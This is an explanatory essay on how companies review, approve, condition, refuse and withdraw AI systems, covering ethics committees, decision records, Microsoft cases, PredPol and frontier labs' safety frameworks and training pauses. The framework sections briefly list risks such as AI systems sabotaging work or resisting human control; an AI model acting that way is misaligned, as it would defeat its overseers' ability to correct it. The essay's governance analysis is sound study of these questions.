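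No study in this debate compares similar companies with and without binding review, so choosing between binding and advisory review depends on judgement. The case for binding power is strongest when the company has most reason to distrust itself, such as when a profitable system could take away people's jobs or freedom or harm their health. The committee could have binding power over those systems and advise on the rest, which would also limit the damage if it proved too cautious.

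### Overrides that someone has to sign

A committee's decisions can be binding while executives remain accountable, if the company makes overriding the committee possible but uncomfortable. Suppose the retailer's committee refuses to approve the system that rejects applicants, but the head of human resources still wants it. If the committee is only advisory, the head of human resources can launch the system anyway. Under an intermediate design, the chief executive would first have to sign a statement explaining why the company will reject people based on a forecast they can't challenge, and send it to the board of directors. The chief executive might do that, but a manager with a weak case may prefer to fix the shift patterns rather than ask for the signature.

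Rosenbacke and colleagues, three of whom work on tools for reviewing decisions, propose something similar for companies that develop the most advanced AI. They want the record of a decision to name the individual who overrode a warning, because a committee can't explain itself afterwards the way a person can. Each company would also publish a map showing who holds each power, who can override it and which body must be told about an override. They accept that the map would show outsiders where to apply pressure. Keeping it internal would avoid most of that risk and still show reviewers whom they have to convince.

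The details decide whether an override is a serious step or another form to fill in:

- The person who signs should be senior to the project's sponsor and shouldn't earn a bonus from the launch.
- The statement should answer the committee's actual reasons. "Strategic importance" isn't an answer to an objection about people's rights.
- The directors should receive the statement and the committee's reply before the launch. If they learn about it at the next quarterly meeting, customers may already be using the product.
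- Only the directors themselves should be able to override a refusal based on the company's list of barred uses.

Schuett and colleagues mention a stricter version, in which the directors can override a decision only with the same majority that the ethics board reached. If four of five reviewers voted to refuse, eight of ten directors would have to vote to proceed. This gives more protection to refusals when the reviewers largely agree.

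Even a well-designed override can become routine. If the chief executive signs one every month and the directors never ask about them, the committee has become advisory again, whatever powers its charter gives it.

Advisory bodies, such as OpenAI's council of experts on well-being, cannot block a system, so they have to rely on other kinds of pressure. They can publish their advice if the company allows it, and their members can resign, as nine of the eleven members of Axon's AI ethics board did in 2022. Resignations can embarrass a company, but each member can resign only once, and fewer critics then remain on the board.

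### Protecting the people who object

A rule against removing committee members for their decisions protects their seats but not their pay or chances of promotion. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenge to a decision to come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the project going ahead. Inside a company, then, a product manager shouldn't write the performance review of someone who has refused the manager's product. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also keep challengers' names out of the public record, so that junior staff can object without being penalized.

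Reviewers can also lose their jobs without any retaliation. One of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees said that responsible AI staff were often among the first to be cut, because employers measured performance by code or efficiency and these staff scored badly. Such measures don't count the harms that reviewers prevent. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees described tension between responsible AI and profit, and a few thought that review teams were especially vulnerable in a downturn.

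A ban on retaliation gives reviewers little protection in a general round of layoffs. A company can protect them better by requiring the directors' consent before anyone dismisses a reviewer, reassigns one against their will or shrinks the review team. It should also judge reviewers by separate performance criteria, such as the quality of their reasoning and whether they finish on time. The criteria should not include the number of refusals, because that would reward reviewers for refusing sound projects.

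The people who know most about a problem are often outside the committee. An engineer may learn that a team changed its answers on the triage form, or that customers are using a product for a purpose the committee excluded. Any worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line, and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this as a model for protecting people who object. A company could similarly let any employee pause a launch for a few days while the committee investigates a specific concern.

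Schuett and colleagues suggest that the review body could be a contact point for whistleblowers. It could take a case to the directors' risk committee and advise the whistleblower on getting legal help. This works only if employees know about the channel and trust it, and if at least one member of the body has experience with such cases. Schuett and colleagues find the role promising but warn that mishandling it could easily make things worse. In a small team, for example, the details of a complaint may identify the person who made it, even if the complaint is anonymous.

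Microsoft instead recently updated its general whistleblower policy and process to cover concerns about AI. Employees may already know about a general channel, and its staff should have experience protecting people who report. But those staff may not understand why a change in a model's purpose matters, so they need a way to consult the reviewers confidentially. A company with both channels should let employees choose between them, because some complaints will be about the review body itself.

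## Making, recording and reopening the decision

Once the members have read the assessment and given their views, the committee has to settle on one of four outcomes:

- It should approve a system that it would accept exactly as the team described it, including the harms that will remain.
- It should approve with conditions when a specific limit would remove its objection and someone outside the team can check that the limit holds.
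- It should send the project back when the answer depends on a fact that nobody has yet and the team could find out.
- It should refuse when it objects to the purpose, when a trial has produced a result that the committee said in advance would stop the project, or when the system would be acceptable only under a condition that nobody can enforce.

A committee that sends a project back should name the fact it needs and stop the work in the meantime. If the work continues, the company may have spent most of the money by the time the team returns. Sending a project back can also be a way to avoid refusing it. After a third round of questions, the team may give up, leaving no recorded refusal for the next team to find. Or the reviewers may give up and approve a project they never accepted. It seems sensible to allow one return for each missing fact and then decide on the available evidence.

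The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers this step in one sentence of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it is now revising. Manage 1.1, in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), calls for an organisation to determine whether a system does what the organisation intended and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". An organisation can therefore find that a system works as intended and still decide not to proceed. NIST also describes an earlier go or no-go decision, which an organisation can make once it understands the system's purpose, setting and likely effects. The companion playbook, NIST's *Manage*, adds that AI may not be the right solution to a business problem.

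Manage 1.1 gives a company a good reason to hold a decision meeting but little help in running one. It sets no level of risk that should stop a project. The playbook's documentation suggestions for this provision concern goals, specifications and metrics, so a company could follow them all without recording why it went ahead.

### Approval with conditions

Conditional approval is attractive because the team can launch, the reviewers can point to safeguards, and no executive has to explain a lost deal. It is also often the right decision, since a narrower product may keep most of the benefit.

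Conditional approval is dangerous when the committee would have refused the system without the conditions. If the team then fails to meet them, the company is running a system that its own reviewers found unacceptable. Suppose a system is acceptable only if the team keeps five promises, and the team has a 90% chance of keeping each one. If the chances are independent, the team keeps all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5), so in about four cases out of ten the company ends up with a system the committee meant to stop.

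Promises made at approval usually fail because nobody follows up on them. A promise such as "The team will monitor the system for bias" has no owner, no date and no stated result that would require switching the system off. A year later, the person who made it may have changed jobs, and the committee may be busy with new cases. The simplest protection is to make the approval expire on a fixed date unless someone outside the team confirms that its conditions are being met, so that the product stops if nobody checks.

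Microsoft's synthetic voice service is an example of a conditional approval with limits the company can enforce. The software could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample, which could help people with impaired speech but could also help someone fake a politician's speech. Reuters reported that Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel debated the service for more than two years and consulted the company's president before allowing its full release in February 2021. Microsoft (2022) later described its layers of control as restricted access, a published set of acceptable uses, and technical checks that the speaker is taking part. The insurer Progressive used the service to voice its advertising character Flo in online customer service.

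The rules in Microsoft's *Limited Access* show how the layers work:

1. Only customers who deal directly with a Microsoft account team can apply, and each must register the use it has in mind.
2. Microsoft approves particular uses, and the customer may use the voice for nothing else. Microsoft can ask the customer to verify its information again later.
3. The customer must have the speaker's explicit written permission.
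4. Before training a voice, the customer uploads a recording in which the speaker acknowledges that the customer will create a synthetic version. Microsoft may compare this recording with the training audio to confirm that both come from the same person.
5. The customer must tell listeners that the voice is synthetic and give them a way to report problems.

Microsoft controls the first, second and fourth steps, and can stop a customer at any of them before a synthetic voice exists. The written permission and the disclosure to listeners depend mostly on the customer's honesty. Microsoft also only "reserves the right" to compare the voices, and does not commit to doing it every time. The rules can't stop an impostor from going to a less careful supplier.

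The conditions have remained in place while the technology has improved greatly. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) announced a model that copies a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio, with no separate training. In its listening tests, listeners preferred the synthetic speech in 45.5% of responses and real recordings in 44%. Almost anyone who has posted a video has published enough audio for such a model, so preventing unauthorised cloning now depends much more on the consent check. Microsoft says that no unlicensed cloning is possible, and according to the *MAI Voice 2 Model Card*, customers who want to clone a voice must still apply through the same access review. Keeping the review was the right decision, but the committee should also ask whether a recorded statement is still good evidence of consent when an impostor might be able to synthesise it.

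### What to write down

A decision record lets someone who wasn't at the meeting understand what the committee decided and check whether the company is complying. It should include the question the committee answered, the evidence, the reasons, any dissent, the conditions with an owner and date for each, who may appeal, and what new facts would reopen the case. A record for the retailer's hiring system could fit on one page:

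| Entry | Decision on forecasts of how long applicants will stay |
|---|---|
| Question | May the company automatically reject job applicants because a model predicts that they will quit within a year? |
| Decision | Refused, by four votes to one. The refusal covers any system, built or bought, that rejects or scores individual applicants on such a forecast, in any of the company's shops. |
| Evidence | The forecasts are accurate for past employees. The system wrongly rejects 20% of reliable applicants in group A and 5% in group B. Nobody has tested it on people the company would have turned away. |
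| Reasons | Applicants cannot answer a forecast about their own future. The model also favours people who put up with shift changes at short notice. A more accurate model would not remove either objection. |
| Dissent | One member would let recruiters see the score beside other evidence, because recruiters already guess who will stay and nobody checks their guesses. |
| Permitted instead | The company may analyse past resignations by shop and shift, without scoring any applicant. |
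| Conditions | The head of data archives the model by 31 March and blocks access to it without the committee's consent. The head of store operations reports on the resignations by 30 September. |
| Appeal | The project's sponsor, any employee or a group representing applicants may appeal to the directors' risk committee within 30 days. |
| Reopening | The committee will consider a score for recruiters if early resignations are still high a year after the shops fix their scheduling, and a trial that hires some applicants whatever their score confirms the forecasts. It will not reconsider automatic rejection on the basis of better accuracy. |

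The wording of the question can affect the decision. If the committee had asked whether the model was accurate and fair enough to use, the same evidence could have supported an approval.

A written dissent shows later reviewers where the case was close. Company lawyers may have good reason not to want one, because it could be damaging evidence in court if the company approved a product over a reviewer's objection and the product then hurt someone. But without a written dissent, the company may be unable to tell afterwards whether its reviewers all missed the danger or a majority outvoted the person who saw it.

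The sponsor of a refused project has a budget at stake and will usually appeal, while the people affected by an approved project may not know it exists. The retailer's record therefore lets employees and applicants' groups appeal too, and the company should give them the same right when it approves a system. An appeal is an argument that the committee misjudged the existing evidence. New evidence should go back to the committee, because it has already studied the case.

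The facts that would reopen a case should be specific enough to check. In October 2020 a Google Cloud committee unanimously turned down a financial firm's request for help deciding whom to lend to, because the system might repeat past discrimination. Reuters reported that the committee told the sales team the unit hoped to build credit products someday, after research on unfair bias had caught up. This was more useful than a bare refusal because staff knew what the obstacle was. But "caught up" was vague, and a sales team with a large client might argue that it had already happened. The committee defined the scope of its refusal better, ruling out every deal related to creditworthiness until the concerns were resolved, so a second bank's request for the same thing couldn't be treated as a new case.

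### How refused projects return

The best evidence on what happens to rejected systems comes from outside companies' review processes. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 algorithms that critics had campaigned to stop, in areas such as policing, hiring, benefits and education. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them, and the other 16 were still in use. From news reports, court documents and other public material, the researchers built a timeline for each case and found six recurring phases:

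1. Discovery: people learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for over a year before a public report revealed it.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and home care nurses estimated how a proposed algorithm for allocating care would affect 1,200 patients.
3. Dissemination: they publicise it. Oregon's human services department dropped a tool for screening reports of child abuse two weeks after an Associated Press story, following a four-year pilot.
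4. Dialogue: the owner responds, or doesn't. When a user posted harmful advice from a US eating disorder charity's chatbot, one of the charity's executives accused the user of lying and later retracted the accusation.
5. Decision: the owner repairs the system, keeps it unchanged or abandons it, or a court or legislature forces it to stop.
6. Death: the owner moves away from the system, and people it harmed seek redress.

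The phases can repeat or occur in a different order, and some cases skip a few. An internal review tries to do the work of the first five phases before anyone outside the company is affected. The death phase also matters to a review body, because in several cases the system didn't really go away.

PredPol, a company that sold software for predicting where crimes would happen, is the clearest example. Cities such as Palo Alto dropped the software, but public records showed that PredPol still had contracts with dozens of other US cities, many of them previously undisclosed. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 another police technology firm, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and continued to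 maintain versions of the predictive software.

Johnson and colleagues count a system as abandoned if at least one place gave it up, so their 24 cases include PredPol, and fewer than 24 systems disappeared completely. Their cases also attracted public campaigns and left enough documents to study, so they can't show how often a project returns after a company quietly refuses it. Chappidi and Singh point out that most of the cases involve systems already in use, which organisations gave up because of real or potential harm.

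The same thing could easily happen inside a company without anyone acting in bad faith. Two years after the retailer's refusal, a new head of recruitment who has never heard of it might buy a "retention insights" package from a supplier. The overseas branch might run a pilot, or a data team might reuse the old model to rank seasonal staff. Public records offer newcomers little help. Johnson and colleagues found that few owners explained why they had abandoned a system.

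The retailer's record guards against this by describing what the system does to people without naming the product. Triage staff can then compare each new proposal, including purchases, with past refusals. NIST's playbook similarly suggests cataloguing failed designs so that teams don't repeat them. The record must also address what the project leaves behind, because a finished model and a working data pipeline make a second attempt much cheaper than the first.

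A broad refusal can also stop harmless projects. For example, the retailer might want to forecast how many staff a shop will lose next summer, which uses much of the same data but without judging individuals. A team that thinks its project is different should be able to get a quick ruling if it explains the difference in writing.

### Withdrawing a system after release

A company may also have to reverse an approval. Microsoft requires its teams to check existing systems against its definitions of sensitive and restricted uses at least once a year. NIST's framework says organisations should have a way to deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and should assign responsibility for doing so. Both are much easier to arrange before launch, when nobody depends on the system.

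Dependence on a system is one of the main obstacles to dropping it. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations could drop a stand-alone chatbot far more easily than an algorithm built into a larger procedure. When courts ruled against software that allocated home care, officials had to train human assessors in a hurry. A review body can reduce this problem by asking for a fallback plan, with a cost estimate, before it approves any system that people will rely on.

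Switching a system off also leaves its past decisions in place. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, the owners didn't reconsider those decisions. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody looked again at résumés that abandoned hiring tools had rejected. British exam boards, by contrast, withdrew all the grades an algorithm had assigned and replaced them with teachers' assessments. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, but hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing. If the retailer had launched its system and later withdrawn it, it should in fairness have invited the rejected applicants to apply again, so it would have needed to keep a list of them.

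### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company announced a review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. On 25 September, Microsoft's president Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

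The withdrawal was partial. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms that the company still provides the ministry with software, cloud and AI services, including translation. The withdrawal may also have come too late to affect the surveillance. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that The Guardian's sources said the data had been transferred in early August, weeks before Microsoft withdrew services, and that the unit, known as Unit 8200, planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to The Guardian's request for comment.

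Microsoft clearly banned mass surveillance but had no reliable way to check whether the customer was complying, so it depended on the customer's word. The company doesn't look at customers' content in this kind of investigation, and Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. With synthetic voice, by contrast, Microsoft can ask for the speaker's recorded statement before the customer gets a voice.

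This makes review before the sale more important, because that is when a supplier can ask what the customer will store, insist on a right to check, or walk away. A review of the product alone would probably have missed the problem, since storage and translation are ordinary services. The customer was the better warning sign, because an intelligence unit that wants to store very large amounts of data warrants questions that a retailer with the same order doesn't. Some customers will refuse to answer on grounds of secrecy, and the supplier then has to decide whether it would still make the sale if its worst plausible guess were true.

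The *Summary* mentions an existing pre-contract process but doesn't say whether this work went through it or what any reviewers concluded, so it would go too far to call this a failure of pre-sale review. Microsoft can evidently review individual requests from this customer when it chooses to. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help with rescuing hostages, approving some requests and denying others.

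The case also suggests that a supplier can monitor compliance with a condition without reading anyone's files. The evidence that supported The Guardian's report came from Microsoft's own business records, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Some of that evidence presumably existed before the report was published. Heavy storage use proves little by itself, and its significance is easier to see in hindsight, but it could have prompted someone to ask the customer for an explanation. Investors had already raised the general concern on 1 July, when 59 shareholders asked Microsoft to report on whether its human rights checks were effective, according to *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*.

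Microsoft has since promised to strengthen its pre-contract review of national security work, re-examine what triggers extra checks, and review how its policies apply when a project's scope or circumstances change. These measures should help with new contracts and with projects that change. But the published plans include neither a right to inspect how a customer uses the services nor routine checks of usage records for forbidden uses, so Microsoft may again learn about a breach from a newspaper.

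## Release decisions for the most capable models

The maker of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models, can't rely on asking customers about their plans the way a cloud storage company can ask an intelligence unit what it plans to store. Millions of people may use the same model for purposes nobody listed. AI laboratories therefore start with the worst that someone could do with a model, or that the model could do by itself. They decide which abilities would be most dangerous, test new models for them, and call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold.

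The best-known rules of this kind are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that resists human control |
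| Main requirement | Safeguards against weapons misuse, and regular public reports on whether the benefits justify the risks | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | A safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | A corporate governance body, which must find the safety case adequate |

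Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how it meets new laws in California and the EU, but described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

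All three sets of rules concern severe harm, so other disputed products, such as OpenAI's "adult mode" for ChatGPT, have to go through a different process.

### Who signs at Anthropic

Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans should go ahead. They don't have to inform the board of directors or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, until after they have decided.

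The procedure is stricter if a major part of the case for going ahead is that rivals' models already create similar risks. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report. This is a good rule, because a company under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to accept that argument. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role", so in practice it will probably be the two executives.

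The officer also approves relevant development and deployment decisions, which appears to include the power to refuse. But the policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and it places no limits on dismissing the officer. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and if a report concerns the officer, at least one board member must receive it.

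Anthropic must use outside reviewers when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out too much for outsiders to judge it. The Trust approves the choice of reviewers and can request other reviews. The reviewers see nearly everything and can publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

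The threshold for automated AI research shows how much judgement these rules involve. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold a year on some measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9) that year.

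On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the finding on what Anthropic expects from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both findings can be true.

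Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to respond with ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better attempts to break its own safeguards. It has to use outside reviewers only if a particular model crosses the threshold, so a forecast about future models may not trigger that duty.

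### Safe enough, or worth making?

These rules mostly concern whether a model is safe enough. A laboratory can satisfy them without explaining what the model is for, what the laboratory would do without it, or whether the people affected can refuse it.

Anthropic comes closest to asking more than whether a model is safe. It must explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks, so in principle it could conclude that a model that seems safe isn't worth having. But Anthropic estimates both the benefits and the risks itself, usually for models that already exist, and the report doesn't have to compare the model with simpler alternatives.

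The policy also warns that rapid progress from automated research could upset the global balance of power. It recommends controls that would stop even a laboratory's own chief executive from getting around the rules on using its most powerful models. This is close to a question of legitimacy, since even a perfectly obedient model could give its owner far too much power. However, the recommendation is part of an industry-wide list that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow if others don't.

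OpenAI's framework can affect whether a model gets built. A model that reaches the lower of its two thresholds, "High", needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", also needs them during development. If OpenAI lacked those safeguards, it would have to hold up development, but only until it had them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger isn't fixed, so the question is "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This would be the most general kind of refusal, but the promise doesn't specify what evidence would trigger it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei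 asserts the hopeful view more than he argues for it.

### The argument from rivals

Anthropic's rules used to be firmer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. A February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

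Anthropic reasoned that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models or influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

OpenAI had made a similar change. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Under its framework, OpenAI can lower its safeguards only if it judges that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. Microsoft, by contrast, told the G7 the same month that it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't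 sufficiently mitigate, though Microsoft judges what is sufficient.

The argument that rivals will release anyway is sometimes correct, but every laboratory can use it at once to excuse its own release. Suppose five laboratories have equally dangerous models, and there is a 10% chance of a disaster if at least one releases its model without safeguards. Each laboratory expects the others to release, so each correctly calculates that its own release adds nothing to the risk. All five then release their models, and together they create the entire 10% risk.

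Critics conclude that the laboratories should try to change what their rivals do. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in one country wouldn't be enough. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Dario Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose great benefits.

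This dispute is mainly about whether rivals would hold back if the company did, which its review body can't settle. But the review body can ask whether the rival's model exists yet. If the company expects to be first, it is creating the risk that others will later cite as a reason to go ahead with their own models.

Anthropic's policy partly accounts for this. If the company has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It may rarely apply, since the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

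### Twelve companies' promises, scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compares the published rules of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria, grouped under identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. It gives reasoning and suggestions for improvement with each of the 780 scores.

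Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score only 54%, but that is three times the median, so much of the shortfall isn't due to a lack of workable ideas.

The gap was widest in governance, which includes decision-making, board oversight and audit. The median there was 20%, while a company that copied the best of its peers would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, the staff who check whether a company follows its own procedures. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and three others got 25% for mentioning a related role.

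Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and that it wasn't clear who made the final decision or had a veto. Several companies measured their risk against competitors', which could let standards decline across the industry. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If a threshold depends on the word "severe", people can change the threshold by interpreting the word differently, even if the document stays the same.

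The scores measure written promises, and they depend more on whether a promise exists than on how good it is. A company might behave better or worse than its document suggests. The scoring also involves judgement, and a laboratory could reasonably object that aviation had decades to develop its methods. Anthropic's 34% is for its policy before the 2026 rewrite, not the current one.

Vague promises may also have become legally safer. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, so a company can lower its risk of being fined by promising less. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

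### Claude Mythos Preview

A company can also choose to limit a model's release when its rules don't require it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

In *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic first had models of this class in February. The models were so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that general access could have helped attackers. Anthropic at first gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It made models of this class generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse.

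Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make such decisions. The policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, but it allows the company to hold a model back for other reasons, as Anthropic evidently did. The restriction is therefore weak evidence of whether the thresholds work, and a different chief executive could have released the model in February under the same rules.

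Amodei said Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay. He was publicly defending the company against a critic, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice. Still, the order of events supports the basic claim that Anthropic had a valuable product and delayed selling it widely for about four months.

Later events support both sides of the argument from rivals. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. Holding back Mythos therefore didn't keep this ability from others for long. But this was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model, and in the meantime defenders had a chance to find and repair weaknesses before most attackers had comparable tools. A temporary restriction suits this danger because a repaired weakness stays repaired, but it would help less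 against a danger that defenders can't fix in a few months.

In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, over fears of misuse such as fake news. It released progressively larger versions over nine months and then published the whole model, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 looks harmless today, which is a reason to expect that some restrictions will prove overcautious, but its example doesn't justify giving everyone immediate access to a model that is good at hacking.

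Both decisions were about models that already existed. Outside partners used Mythos, and somebody could have stolen it. Models that companies keep to themselves can also do harm, especially when they help build their successors. A review only at public release would come too late for these risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses unreleased models and a review before the company uses a model internally.

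### Blocking a model before anyone trains it

In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to an announcement by Amodei. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its makers intend. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described this as a pause in general releases, but the six weeks apply to training.

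The delay slowed Anthropic's development work. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from building better models to safety and security work. The company continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors.

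OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories set such limits in advance. Each would adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly pretrained model predicts text, and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warned of drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so a laboratory could stay within a limit based only on loss and still make its models much more dangerous.

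A company can drop a voluntary limit whenever it wants, so Amodei proposes legislation that would let government agencies block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The legislation would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed only a power to block or deter deployment.

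This would give someone outside the company the power to refuse, and an agency answerable to voters has a better claim to make such decisions than a laboratory's executives. But the agency would still judge whether the safeguards match the model's abilities, so a company that met the standard could train the model for any purpose.

The main political objection is that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves. In September, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, saw self-interest behind the alarm about AI. In December, Axios reported that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", or regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Supporters of regulation share some of this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong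 Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

The critics have a point, because Anthropic already employs the specialists and hosts the evaluators that its proposal would require, while a newcomer would have to pay for them before it had comparable income. If the agency relied on the leading laboratories to write its tests, the tests would probably suit those laboratories' methods. The Decoder reported that the June proposal would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and also pass a financial threshold, such as $500 million in AI revenue. A small company would therefore be exempt at first but face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

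The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would most slow the company with the best model and give others time to catch up. It also doesn't support leaving the decision with developers. Sacks would make safety their responsibility, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, but the most powerful developers are the same incumbents. Legislators who worry about capture could have the agency write its own tests, publish its reasons for blocking or allowing a model, and use fees on the largest companies to pay for evaluations of smaller ones.

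## Projects that a review stopped or narrowed

Companies rarely explain why they refused to build something, so most of what outsiders know about refusals comes from interviews and leaked records. Reuters collected the best-known cases in its 2021 investigation of review bodies at Google, IBM and Microsoft. Its main sources were the companies' ethics chiefs. They knew the cases well, but they had a reason to show that their committees could reject projects, and they could choose which refusals to describe. Later documents let outsiders check some of their claims and find out what became of the decisions.

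### Google Cloud's refusal to score borrowers

In the best documented of these cases, Google Cloud refused in October 2020 to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. According to Reuters, the unit expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. By refusing, Google gave up one custom contract of unknown value and an early start in that market.

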